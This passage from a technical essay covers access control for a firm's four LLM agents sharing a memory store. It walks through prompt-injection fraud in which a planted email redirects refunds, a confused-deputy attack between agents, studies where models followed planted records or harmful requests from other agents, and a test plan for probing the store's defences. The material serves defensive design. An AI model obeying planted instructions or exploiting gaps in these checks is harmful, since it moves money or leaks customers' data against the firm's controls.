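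In the same article, Sophos acknowledges that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. It advises assuming that an attacker will take over the model and limiting the damage with controls outside the model. Sophos sells security products, but its advice rests on the firm's inability to estimate $p$ when somebody else picks the input, not on how common attacks are.

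For a compromised or misaligned agent, then, the firm should limit the worst case instead of the average. With a cap of $D$ euros on each day's payments and $T$ days between reviews, the most it can lose before anyone looks is

$$W = D \times T$$

A cap on single payments isn't enough. If Payments may send up to 500 euros at a time, a fraudster can collect 8,400 euros in 17 payments. With a cap of 2,000 euros on the daily total, he can take at most 10,000 in a working week, or 2,000 if an employee reviews the payments every evening. The firm can set the cap by working backwards from the loss it could bear. The cap should apply to all the firm's agents combined, because one planted text may steer several of them at once.

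This formula doesn't use a failure rate, so it also holds for a misaligned agent with a perfect record. For data other than money, the firm can cap how many records an agent may change in a day. For some writes, the worst case is intolerable even once. A single change to an account number redirects the customer's next refund, whatever its size, so no agent that outsiders can reach should make that change directly.

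### Secrecy labels

Caps restrict what an agent can do in one step. In the refund fraud, the false account number passed through three agents that each stayed within their limits, so the firm also needs rules about how information may move. Research on military computers produced such rules in the 1970s. Under these rules, the system gives every agent and every item a level and compares the two levels at each read and write.

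Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid the foundations of the best-known model for secrecy. In its later form, it has two main rules:

1. An agent may read an item only if the agent's secrecy level is at least as high as the item's.
2. An agent may write to an item only if the agent's level is no higher than the item's.

Without the second rule, an agent cleared to read bank balances could copy one into a note that everyone can see. Together, the two rules ensure that secret information can only move upwards, even if the agents misbehave. Levels can also combine a rank with a set of subject areas, so that clearance for refunds gives no access to payroll. These levels form a lattice, which the tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains.

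Suppose the firm makes account numbers and balances confidential and everything else ordinary. Intake, which has only ordinary clearance, can't read a balance and so can't email one to a stranger. Payments has confidential clearance, so it can read account numbers, but it can't mark a refund as paid on the ordinary task board unless the firm makes an exception, because the entry might contain confidential data.

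The rules don't prevent the fraud, because they let low agents write to high items. Intake can overwrite an account number that it isn't allowed to read, and the fraudster only needs it to replace that number with his own.

### Integrity labels

Biba (1977) addressed this gap in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the US Air Force. He distinguished direct sabotage, which he compared to a knife attack, from indirect sabotage, which he compared to poisoning somebody's food. In the firm's store, overwriting an account number would be direct sabotage, while leaving a false note that the Planner later acts on would be indirect.

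Biba's strict policy covers both by turning the secrecy rules upside down:

1. An agent may read only items whose integrity level is at least as high as its own.
2. An agent may write only to items whose level is no higher than its own.
3. An agent may call on another agent only if that agent's level is no higher than its own.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose information travels from item $o_1$ through agent $s_1$ to item $o_2$, then through agent $s_2$ to $o_3$, and so on. Writing $I$ for the integrity level, the first two rules give, at every step,

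$$I(o_{i+1}) \le I(s_i) \le I(o_i)$$

Information's integrity level can never rise as it moves between agents, so text from a stranger can't reach a trusted field, however many agents pass it on. Biba points out that this holds only if somebody has assigned the levels properly.

The firm might use level 3 for confirmed payment data, level 2 for tasks and research results, and level 1 for anything from outside. Among the agents, Payments gets level 3, Research and the Planner get level 2, and Intake gets level 1. The fraud then fails at the first step, because Intake can't write to the account number. Refunds fail too, because the Planner can't read what customers have written and Payments can't read the Planner's tasks. Biba acknowledged that the strict policy puts many items out of an agent's reach.

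His looser ring policy keeps the limits on writing but lets every program read everything, so each program must judge for itself whether what it reads is sound. A conventional program can do this with tests that a programmer has verified, but language models are poor at it. Ahn and Chang's agents, for example, deferred to planted records. The ring policy would still stop Intake from changing account numbers, but it wouldn't stop Payments from acting on a bad task.

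#### Separate labels for secrecy and integrity

Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. If one label served for both, an agent could read only items at its own level, because the secrecy rule blocks reading higher-level items and the integrity rule blocks reading lower-level ones. Nothing could then pass between levels. Ray (2018) draws this conclusion in lecture slides and recommends independent labels. The firm's refund policy, for example, needs low secrecy and high integrity, because every agent should be able to read it and none should change it.

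An agent's two levels can differ, even though Biba expected a person's to be similar, reasoning that someone who can keep a secret is unlikely to commit sabotage. The research agent makes many mistakes, but if it can't send anything outside the firm, the firm can let it read confidential records while trusting little of what it writes.

### How one email drags every agent down

Biba's low-water-mark policy tries to avoid the blocked reads. An agent may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the least trustworthy item it has read:

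$$I_{\text{new}}(s) = \min\{I(s), I(o)\}$$

From then on, it may write only to items at or below its new level. Suppose all four agents start the morning at level 3:

1. Intake reads an email and drops to level 1. Its summary enters the store at level 1.
2. The Planner reads the summary, drops to level 1 and posts its tasks at that level.
3. Payments reads a refund task and drops to level 1. It can no longer mark refunds as paid, because that field is at level 3.
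4. Research picks up its next task from the Planner and drops as well.

A single email has dropped all four agents to the lowest level. This happens quickly even in a store with little outside text. If 2% of the items are at level 1 and an agent reads at random, it has an 87% chance of reading at least one of them in 100 reads.

Biba called this "rather disagreeable behavior" and noted that the only way to recover is to restart the program. Restarting is easier for an LLM agent than for a program in 1977, because the firm can open a new session with an empty context. But if the new session loads notes from the shared store, the agent's integrity level drops again as soon as it reads a note that came from outside.

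In another version, an item's level also falls when a low-level agent writes to it. Biba thought this unsuitable for a working system, since careless agents would eventually bring everything down to the lowest level. This version also doesn't prevent bad changes, though it makes them visible.

The variant that seems most useful for agents records the lowest level of anything that could have influenced each item, without enforcing anything. An account number that Intake had copied from an email would have level 1, and a mediator in front of Payments could hold any refund to that account. Recorded levels fall over time, as enforced ones do, so the firm needs a controlled way to raise an item's level after someone has confirmed the item.

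### Changes only through certified procedures

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney offered such a way in a 1987 paper that compared military with commercial security. It prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Clark and Wilson started from bookkeeping, where a clerk never simply edits the ledger but fills in a form that the firm's procedures then process. Applied to a shared store, their model works as follows:

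1. The firm lists the data it wants to protect and writes tests for whether that data is valid. For example, the refunds marked as paid must add up to the payments on the bank statement.
2. Only certified procedures may change protected data. Certifying a procedure means establishing that it always turns valid data into valid data.
3. A table specifies who may run which procedure on which data, and splits sensitive jobs between different parties.
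4. Every procedure writes enough to a log for somebody to reconstruct what happened.
5. A procedure that takes in outside data must either convert it into valid data or reject it.
6. Only people with the authority to certify a procedure may change its entries in the table, and they may not run it themselves.

For the refunds, the firm could set up three procedures. Intake may run "record a reported change", which stores the customer's claim without touching the account number. An employee may run "confirm an account", which requires a call to a phone number that hasn't changed in the last 30 days and then updates the account. Payments may run "pay a refund", which always takes the account from the confirmed field. The fraudster's email is stored only as a claim, and the employee's call to the real customer stops the fraud. Genuine account changes still go through, whereas Biba's strict rules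 would have blocked them.

Splitting a job between two agents protects less than splitting it between two people. A firm might let the same clerk prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never both for the same voucher, so that stealing requires two people to collude. Two agents can fail together without colluding. If both read the same planted text, or run on the same model and make the same mistake, the second agent's approval adds almost no protection. For the account numbers, the second party should therefore be a person or a source that the email can't have influenced.

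The model also requires someone to define what counts as valid data and to show that each procedure keeps the data valid. This is practical for amounts, dates and account numbers, but not for free-form notes. Nobody can certify a procedure this way if it relies on a language model's judgment. The firm should keep notes out of the protected data and ensure that no certified procedure follows instructions contained in them.

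### Meta's Rule of Two

Labels and procedures take work to set up. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker screen for prompt injection. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

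An agent that needs all three, and can't start a new session with a fresh context between them, should not run without supervision, which can be human approval of its actions or another reliable form of validation. Meta drew on a similar rule for the Chromium browser and on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The Rule of Two is broader than the trifecta because C includes any change of state, not only sending data out.

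In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can block the attack by removing any one of the three properties. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

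With an open shared store, all four of the firm's agents have all three properties. Intake reads email, sees customer records and changes them. The other three never see an email, but they read entries that Intake wrote from emails, see the same customer records, and write to the store or move money.

The firm could also follow the rule for each agent separately and still be exposed. Suppose Intake loses access to the customer records and may only add notes, which leaves it with A and C. Payments reads no email, so it appears to have only B and C. But if Payments reads Intake's notes, the two agents together have all three, and the attack passes from Intake to Payments. The rule therefore has to cover everything that reaches an agent, including what arrives through the store. In one of Meta's own examples, a coding agent with access to production systems, the developer filters everything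 that enters the agent's context by who wrote it. Doing the same for Payments requires a reliable record of who wrote each entry in the store.

Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough", and objects that asking a person to confirm actions shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". SC World objects that the agents people want have to read their data, understand outside information and act on it. It says pilot projects have failed because developers restricted the agents until they were no longer useful.

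Meta concedes much of this. It gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning, and says that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit into the rule. It also says that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and does not cover agents' own mistakes. But the post's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Whether A and C are safe together depends on what the firm counts as sensitive. A list of notes may seem harmless, but if another agent pays refunds based on those notes, write access to them is access to a sensitive system.

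The rule is therefore most useful for finding dangerous combinations early. An agent that passes can still need a check because it makes serious mistakes. If an agent fails, the firm can often keep it in its role by mediating only some of its operations rather than supervising the whole agent.

### Decisions for the four agents

For each operation, the firm can now go through three questions in order:

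1. Does the agent's job require this operation? If not, the agent gets no access.
2. What is the worst an attacker could do with it, directly or through agents that read the result? If the firm couldn't bear the loss, it has to mediate the operation and cap it, or withhold it.
3. Does a check cost less than the ordinary mistakes it would catch? If so, the firm should mediate. Otherwise, direct access is fine.

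The order matters because someone could otherwise use a low failure rate in the third step to justify accepting a disaster in the second. In the table, "direct" and "mediated" each cover both reading and writing, and "read-only" means direct reading with no writing. Two cells give separate rules for reading and writing.

| Data in the store | Intake | Research | Planner | Payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
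| Account numbers for refunds | None | None | None | Read-only |
| Changes that customers have reported | Adds entries directly, can't read | None | Mediated | None |
| Phone numbers and email addresses | Mediated | None | None | None |
| Postal addresses and company owners | Mediated | Reads directly, writes through the mediator | Read-only | None |
| Research notes | None | Direct | Read-only | None |
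| Ordinary tasks | None | Read-only | Direct | None |
| Refund tasks | None | None | Mediated | Read-only |
| Payments and their status | None | None | Read-only | Mediated |

More than half of the cells in the table are "none", so applying least privilege fills in most of it before any calculation. Jing and colleagues likewise suggest that dividing memory and privileges between agents may remain an effective defence for longer than filtering prompts.

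Intake has the best test results and the least direct access of the four agents. It can add a customer's claim to a list but can't read other customers' claims there, because a hostile email could get it to disclose them. The mediator sends the Planner only the customer's identity and the kind of change reported, not the customer's text. The Planner then posts a task for an employee to call the customer. The employee records the confirmation through the procedure for account changes, so a Planner that tends to close tasks early can't confirm an account by marking a task complete.

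Research keeps direct access to its notes, since no payment depends on them. The addresses and company owners it supplies go into customer records that other agents rely on, and the break-even points of 47 and 8 euros favour checking them. Its notes may contain text planted in archived documents, and that text could steer the Planner. The Planner can still post ordinary tasks directly because only Research takes them, and Research cannot pay anyone or contact anyone outside. When the Planner posts a refund task, the mediator recomputes the amount from the invoices.

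For payments, the firm can combine the cost rule with the cap. A short program tests every payment against the daily limit of 2,000 euros. An employee also approves any refund above 280 euros, roughly the point at which the more expensive check becomes worth its cost. When the firm owes somebody 8,400 euros, a manager has to raise the limit.

The arrangement causes delays that the original unrestricted sharing didn't. A customer who really has changed banks waits until an employee reaches him by phone, and a corrected phone number may wait in a queue overnight. If customers start to complain, the firm can raise its estimate of $b$ and recalculate the third step, but not the second. It should also revisit all three questions whenever an agent gets a new tool or source. For instance, if Payments started to read customers' replies to its payment notices, strangers could write to it directly,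 and its read-only access to account numbers would become a way to leak them.

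## Writing access rules and enforcing them on every path

The firm's decision table has 32 cells, 17 of which are marked "none". To enforce the table, the firm can write rules for the other 15 and have the store refuse everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default because somebody complains when a missing permission leaves an agent stuck, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an intruder finds it.

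A rule names an agent or person, a kind of item and an operation, and may add a condition. Some of the firm's rules might look like this:

| Who | Item | Operation | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | Account number | Read | The customer has an open refund task |
| Intake | Reported changes | Add an entry | None |
| Research | Postal address | Change | Through the mediator |
| Employee | Account number | Change | Through the "confirm an account" procedure |

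The condition on Payments is stricter than the decision table, which let Payments read every account number. If Payments can look up only the account numbers of customers it is about to pay, planted text can't make it reveal the whole list.

The program that runs the store has to apply these rules. An instruction in Intake's prompt never to touch account numbers is text in the same context as the fraudster's email, and the model may follow the email instead. If the program checks each request against the rules after the model has chosen its action, the result doesn't depend on what influenced the model. But the program has to be able to identify the sender of each request.

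### An identity for each agent

If all four agents log in with one key, the store can't tell Intake from Payments, so it can't apply different rules to them. Each agent therefore needs its own key. The software around the model should attach the key to every request so that the key never enters the model's context, where planted text could get the model to copy it into a note. The store should also identify the agent by its key and ignore any name in the request, because otherwise Intake could claim to be Payments.

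Ordinary login systems fit agents badly. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that these systems are designed for a person or a stable service account, while an agent may exist for a single task or change roles between tasks. (AGNTCY offers its own identity service, so it has an interest in this problem.) On a busy morning the firm might run thirty copies of Intake. If each session has its own identity, tied to the Intake role, the firm can write the rules once for the role and still trace a bad entry to the session and email that produced it.

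*AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a proposal under discussion at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would have agents sign their requests cryptographically so that a store could decide on access from the agent's identity alone. A signature proves that a request came from Intake, but a compromised agent signs with the same key, so the signature can't show whether someone manipulated Intake into sending the request.

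The store also needs a scope for each item. This is easy for fixed fields, because one rule can cover every account number, for example. Free-form notes are harder, since a note can contain anything the agent writing it has read. If agents choose the scope of their own notes, a compromised agent can publish whatever it can read. It's safer for the store to give each new note a narrow scope and widen it only when a rule allows it.

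### Access lists and capabilities

The firm can store its rules as access lists attached to the items or as capabilities held by the agents. Access lists make it easier to check who can change a field such as an account number. They also make it simpler to withdraw a permission, because the firm deletes one name and that agent's next request fails. Capabilities make it easier to see what a fraudster could reach by taking over Intake. They also make delegation simpler, because an agent can hand a capability to a helper, whereas only somebody with the right to edit an access list can add the helper to it.

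Access lists and capabilities also differ in what a request contains. Under an access list, Payments names an item, and the store looks up whether Payments may have it. The store doesn't check why Payments wants the item or who prompted the request. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because the permission applies to everything the agent does without the agent saying which permission it is using or for whom. With capabilities, the agent has to present the specific permission with the request.

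### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* shows why this matters. A company let customers run a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

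The customer had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had that right only because it needed to save statistics, and the operating system could not distinguish writes the compiler made for itself from writes it made for the customer. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file. He had none for the billing file, so he could not have made the compiler write to it.

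The Research agent can use Payments in the same way. The decision table gives Research no access to refund tasks or payments, but suppose the two agents can exchange messages:

1. Research reads an archived document in which a customer has planted text, and then tells Payments that the bank returned refund 212 and that it needs to go out again.
2. Payments asks the payment program to pay refund 212.
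3. The program checks that Payments may pay refunds, that the account is the confirmed one and that the total is under the daily limit. All of this is true, and the customer gets his money twice.

To prevent this, the firm can remove Payments' standing permission to pay. When the mediator approves a refund task from the Planner, it issues a capability to pay that refund once, for the approved amount, to the confirmed account. The first payment uses up the capability for refund 212, so a second attempt fails even if Research persuades Payments to make it. If Research persuades Payments to use its capability for refund 213 instead, the firm pays a refund it owed anyway.

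A capability doesn't help if the mediator issues it for a refund that nobody is owed, so the mediator first recomputes the amount from the invoices. A language model is also a worse deputy than a compiler. Hardy's customer could mislead the compiler only about a file name, but Payments reads requests in prose, which can mislead it in more ways. All 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested carried out a harmful request from another agent.

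### Narrowing, delegating and revoking

Suppose Research may read every customer's postal address and starts a helper agent to check one of them. It can pass on a narrower capability, to read the address of customer 4417 until six o'clock. The helper can't read other addresses or change this one, and if it starts another helper, it can't give away more than it has. If $P_0$ is the original set of permitted actions and $r_i$ the restriction added at step $i$, the agent at the end of the chain has

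$$P_k = P_0 \cap r_1 \cap r_2 \cap \dots \cap r_k$$

Intersecting permissions never adds access, so the firm can let agents delegate without reviewing each case. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft standard for agents' access tokens, likewise defines delegation as the transfer of a subset of privileges, and ties each token to a task.

The formula doesn't work for budgets. An agent that may spend 2,000 euros could give two helpers a capability for 2,000 euros each. Neither helper can spend more than the original agent, but together they can spend 4,000 euros. The payment program has to keep one shared counter for all the copies.

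Revoking is harder, because nobody can recall a copied string. One solution is to give the agent a reference to a table entry instead of to the item itself. The store checks the table on each use, so deleting the entry disables the capability for the agent and everyone it has passed it to. The other solution is to make tokens expire quickly. If a token lasts an hour and the store can't cancel it, an agent that changes a record every ten seconds could make 360 more changes after the firm decides to stop it. AGNTCY's own service evaluates its policies at each call rather than when it issues a token, so a policy change can apply from the next call. None of these methods erases what an agent has already read.

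A capability also has to be hard to forge and steal. "Refund 212" is neither, because anybody can guess that there is a refund 213. Nobody can guess a long random string, but if an agent writes it into a shared note, every reader of the note can use it. The firm can keep such strings out of the model's context, as with the agents' keys. It can also tie a capability to the agent's key, so a thief would need both.

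### A record open to anyone who knew its number

A company can have sound access rules and agent identities and still fail to enforce the rules on one path. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service already in use. They acknowledge that this is not an independent audit; three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw.

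MemClaw calls each customer organisation a tenant and divides a tenant's agents into groups called fleets. A record can be open to one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. Each agent's key has a permission level. Level 0 allows only reading, level 1 adds writing within the agent's own fleet, level 2 adds reading from other fleets, and level 3 adds writing to them.

On 30 May 2026, Margalit and colleagues gave an agent at level 1 the identifier of a record from another fleet. The service returned the record when it should have refused. It had correctly identified the agent from its key and discarded any name in the request, but the code that fetched records by identifier ignored the result and checked only whether the agent and the record belonged to the same tenant.

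While the gap was open, anyone in the tenant could use a record's identifier as a capability, though nobody had designed it as one. If an agent had mentioned the identifier in a widely shared note, every reader would have gained access to the record. The reference monitor's first condition, a check on every request, should rule out this failure.

The company fixed the code the next day, and Margalit and colleagues ran 96 more attempts. Agents at level 1 failed in all 36 attempts to read another fleet's records. Agents at level 2, which are allowed to read them, succeeded in all 36 of theirs, so the fix hadn't blocked all access. The service now answers a forbidden request with "not found", so it doesn't confirm that the record exists. Outsiders can't repeat the original test, so the evidence for the gap is limited to one small trial and the researchers' reading of the code. The account is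 believable because the company had little to gain from inventing a flaw in its own product.

The service also makes it hard to share a record properly, because moving one to another agent requires level 3, even within the same fleet. Margalit and colleagues argue that this treats everyday sharing as an administrative job. The requirement may also weaken security, because a developer whose agents need to share will be tempted to give them all level 3.

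### Search results that disagree

Agents find records by searching more often than by identifier. The paper reports two very different results for search and doesn't reconcile them. In one test, search exposed 72 of 164 items that the agent shouldn't have seen. In another, outsiders found nothing in 80 attempts.

For the first test, the researchers set up four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, using the secret's own wording. Of the 192 searches, 28 were legitimate, and the other 164 break down as follows:

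- 72 were for a fleet's secret by agents from other fleets.
- 72 were for an agent's private secret by agents from other fleets.
- 20 were for an agent's private secret by members of the same fleet.

In the second test, one agent stored 40 facts for its fleet, and two agents from outside the fleet searched for each of them once. The test involved no private records, so both results could be right if search protected fleet records well and private ones badly. All 72 leaks would then come from the 92 searches for private secrets, a leak rate of 78%. Only 20 of those searches were made within a fleet, so at least 52 leaks crossed from one fleet to another.

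Ranking could also have affected the results. MemClaw returns at most 20 results, ordered by similarity, which is enough for eight secrets but not for 40 similar facts, so an outsider might have missed a fact that the service would otherwise have returned to it. The effect was probably small, since agents inside the fleet found the facts in 117 of 120 cases, although they could keep trying for 30 seconds and the outsiders had one attempt. Slow indexing is an unlikely cause, because in a separate test new facts appeared in the first search after they were stored.

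Margalit and colleagues attribute the leaks to how the fleet filter works alongside similarity ranking, but this doesn't explain why 80 searches leaked nothing. A breakdown of the 72 leaks by type of secret would show whether private records were the problem. Until then, a firm shouldn't take those 80 searches as evidence that search is safe. Even taken alone, zero leaks in 80 searches is compatible with a leak rate of up to 4.6%.

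The agents in the first test used a key that was valid for the whole tenant, and each search named the agent's own fleet as a filter. The leaks therefore show that the filter failed, but not what an agent with its own restricted key would have found. After the fix, the researchers retested only fetches by identifier.

A filter in the request is weak protection because a compromised agent can leave it out or name another fleet. The store should instead derive the filter from the agent's key and apply it before ranking. If the store picks the 20 closest matches first and then removes the forbidden ones, an agent may get an empty list even though the store has records it could use.

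### Who wrote it, and from what

MemClaw did better at tracing authorship. Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of four records, each chain describing a technical incident from observation through hypothesis and remedy to verification. Every record listed the one it built on. The researchers could follow all 50 chains from the last record back to the first, and the recorded author was correct at every step. Following a chain took about 1.2 seconds.

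Earlier runs lost some chains because the service accepts only ten writes per second and rejected the rest, so a busy system can have gaps in its history. Every writer in the test also stated its source honestly, and the service preserved that statement. An agent that wants to hide where an account number came from can omit the source or name a respectable one. The firm's store should therefore record what each agent has read during a session, without relying on the agent to report it.

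Once the store has such a record, access rules can use it. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe permissions as two graphs. One links people to the agents they may use, and the other links agents to the resources they may reach, such as databases and tools. Each note carries a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it and the resources they used. When agent $a$ works for user $u$ at time $t$, it may draw on the notes

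$$M(u,a,t) = \{\, m \mid A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \ \text{and}\ R(m) \subseteq R(a,t) \,\}$$

$A(m)$ is the set of agents that worked on note $m$, and $R(m)$ is the set of resources that went into it. $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents that user $u$ may use, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources that agent $a$ may reach. The user needs access to every agent in $A(m)$, and the agent needs access to every resource in $R(m)$.

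Suppose Research writes a note about a company's owner, using the firm's archive and a paid credit register. The Planner may use the archive but not the register, so it can't read the note, even if the note never mentions the register. If the firm later cancels Research's own access to the register, Research can no longer read the note either. The rule uses the permissions in force when the note is read, so nobody has to search the store for everything that came from the register.

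The rule can be too strict, because a summary of ten sources is available only to agents with access to all ten, even though it may contain nothing confidential. Rezazadeh and colleagues allow for policies that remove names or sensitive details before a note enters shared memory, but the firm then has to rely on the removal being done correctly. A summary also has to inherit the sources of the notes it summarises, or an agent could bypass the rule by summarising a summary.

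This design protects confidentiality much better than integrity. If the Planner may use the archive, it may also read a note based on a document in which a fraudster has planted text. The firm still needs the integrity labels from its earlier rules to stop such a note from affecting a payment.

### Relying on the model to keep secrets

The designs so far keep forbidden records away from the model. A simpler one gives the model everything, tells it who is asking and what the rules are, and relies on it to withhold the rest. *GATEMEM* (2026) tested how well this and several other arrangements work. In its 91 simulated episodes, an assistant serves many people in a hospital, office, school or household, who all contribute to one memory. An episode has about 223 turns and 13 people on average. The assistant answers 2,218 test questions in total, divided almost equally into three types:

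- An authorised person asks for current information, and the assistant should answer fully.
- Someone asks for more than he is entitled to, and the assistant should refuse or leave out the protected part.
- Someone asks about information that a person has asked the assistant to delete, and the assistant should reply that it has no such memory.

The benchmark combines the shares of useful answers $U$, access violations $A$ and deletion failures $F$ into one score, $U(1-A)(1-F)$. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. "Full history" means the model saw everything said so far. "Plain search" means the system retrieved passages that seemed relevant, and "search with access rules" means it also took into account who was asking.

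| | Useful answers | Access violations | Deletion failures | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital: full history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1 |
| Hospital: plain search | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7 |
| Hospital: search with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8 |
| Office: full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Office: plain search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0 |
| Office: search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0 |

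No arrangement did well on all three measures. In the hospital, adding access rules to the search more than halved the violations, but the assistant also refused many people who were entitled to an answer. In the office, the same change improved all three measures. The conflict between usefulness and protection therefore depends partly on how well the system handles the rules, and a firm shouldn't assume that every gain in safety will mean fewer useful answers.

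In the hospital results, the model also committed more than twice as many violations with plain search as with the full history, so giving a model less information doesn't always make it more discreet. People in these episodes state their permissions and deletion requests in conversation, and the system stores them with everything else. A search may then find a patient's diagnosis but miss her request that the assistant not tell her sister. *GATEMEM* reports that shallow searches often miss the evidence a model needs to decide what to withhold, as well as the evidence it needs to answer. This is a good reason to keep access rules in a separate table that the store checks every time.

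Most access failures came from indirect questions. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was the one from dermatology or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. Two memory systems labelled their answers "redacted" and then told her which chart it was. A program that checks only for that label would have passed both answers. Deleted information came back in similar ways, such as when someone asked the assistant to confirm it with a yes or no.

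The rates somewhat overstate the leaks. A plain refusal counts as a failure on a deletion question even if it reveals nothing, because the expected reply is that the assistant has no memory of the item. The score also penalizes a useless answer and a leak equally, though a hospital wouldn't consider them equally bad. The benchmark covers only what the assistant tells people, so it can miss a deleted item that is still in a database or an old summary where another agent can find it.

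Even the best arrangement in the hospital failed on about one in ten access questions, and the people asking weren't using repeated automated attacks. The firm can let a model decide how to phrase a reply, but an account number that Intake must never disclose shouldn't be in Intake's context.

### What the common protocols leave open

Many firms will connect their agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools and data, or Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to each other. Both help with identity, but neither determines what each agent may do.

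Access control is optional in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), servers that agents reach over the web should use OAuth, the established standard for giving a program limited access through a token. Programs on the same machine should instead take their credentials from their environment. If the firm starts all four agents in one environment, they may share credentials.

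For servers that do use OAuth, the specification requires an agent to send its token with every request and the server to check that the token was issued for that server. The server must not accept any other token or pass one on. This prevents a common form of the confused deputy, in which a server uses a token meant for one service to act on another.

An OAuth token's scopes, which are labels such as "files:read", determine what it permits. If a token isn't sufficient, the server can reply with the required scopes, and the agent can ask for a new token. Under the specification, agents should request the old scopes together with the new ones so that they don't lose permissions they still need. As a result, an agent that needed write access once will keep asking for it, and the firm has to drop the extra scope itself when the task is finished.

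The firm also has to define the scopes. "Read customer records" could cover every customer or only one, and MCP doesn't require the narrower scope. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, explains that one server issues the token, and the server that holds the data then enforces the scopes and its own policy. The firm's 15 rules belong in that policy.

This policy matters more now that the Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the agent a handle, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. A handle is easy to copy into a shared note, so the server should also check the agent's token on every call. Otherwise, the handle will become another identifier that lets anyone who knows it open a record.

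The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, covers agents that may belong to different companies. It describes them as independent and "potentially opaque", meaning one agent may know nothing about how another works inside. An agent can publish a signed card that describes its skills and the scopes each one requires, and every operation on a task needs an access check. According to AGNTCY, which quotes the specification at length, the protocol lets whoever builds the agent decide what to check.

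An A2A agent that lacks permission can pause its task and ask for authorisation. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause too and pass the request up, until it reaches a person. Suppose Payments has to refund 8,400 euros but its limit is 2,000. It pauses, the Planner pauses, and a manager approves. A2A doesn't define what this approval covers, how long it lasts or how the manager can withdraw it, but agents must not assume that it extends to later messages on the same task. The firm therefore has to turn the manager's approval into a separate capability that lets Payments pay this refund to this account once, before tonight.

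A2A requests also have no field that names the operation. The receiving agent has to infer the operation from the text, so a program that checks requests in transit has nothing definite to compare with a rule. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration must only narrow what the sender could already do, because a compromised agent can declare anything. Nobody has registered such an extension yet, and AGNTCY's service doesn't issue permissions tied to an A2A task either.

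### Tests before the agents start work

The firm can check its rules with a script that uses each agent's real key. With seventeen forbidden cells, two operations (reading and writing) and five paths to the data, the script makes up to 170 attempts, which is few enough to run every night.

1. For every "none" in the decision table, try to read and write the item by field name, by identifier, through search, through an export and with ordinary file tools. The store should refuse each time without revealing whether the item exists.
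2. For every "mediated" cell, try the same operation without going through the mediator.
3. Send a request with Intake's key that claims to come from Payments. The store should treat it as Intake's.
4. Search for a hidden item by its exact wording, first with no filter and then with another agent's filter. Include private items as well as group items.
5. Have Research ask Payments to repeat a refund, and make Payments agree. The payment program should still refuse.
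6. Pass on a narrowed capability and try to widen it, spend its budget through two copies at once, and use it after revoking it.
7. Delete an item, then look for it in summaries, search results and yes-or-no answers.
8. Run every permitted operation too, because a store that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

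## Building the component that checks requests

The firm's nightly tests can show whether a request gets past the mediator, but not whether the mediator decides well. Its hardest case begins when Intake reads that a customer has a new bank account. Intake may add this claim directly to the list of reported changes. Getting the new number into the field that Payments uses takes seven steps:

1. The mediator authenticates the request. It identifies the Intake session by its key and looks up which email that session had read.
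2. It parses the request into a fixed form with a customer number, the kind of change, the new account number and the email's identifier. A request with missing or extra fields fails here, and the email's wording goes no further.
3. It checks policy. The rules let Intake propose an account number but not enter one, so the mediator treats the request as a proposal.
4. It checks content. A short program tests the check digits and looks for warning signs, such as the same account proposed for two customers or a phone number that changed in the last 30 days.
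5. It stages the proposal where Payments can't read it. The old number stays in the record, and the mediator holds this customer's refunds for now.
6. An employee calls the customer. If the customer confirms the number, the mediator commits the change by writing it to the payment field.
7. The mediator logs the session, the email, the rules it applied, the employee's name, and the old and new numbers.

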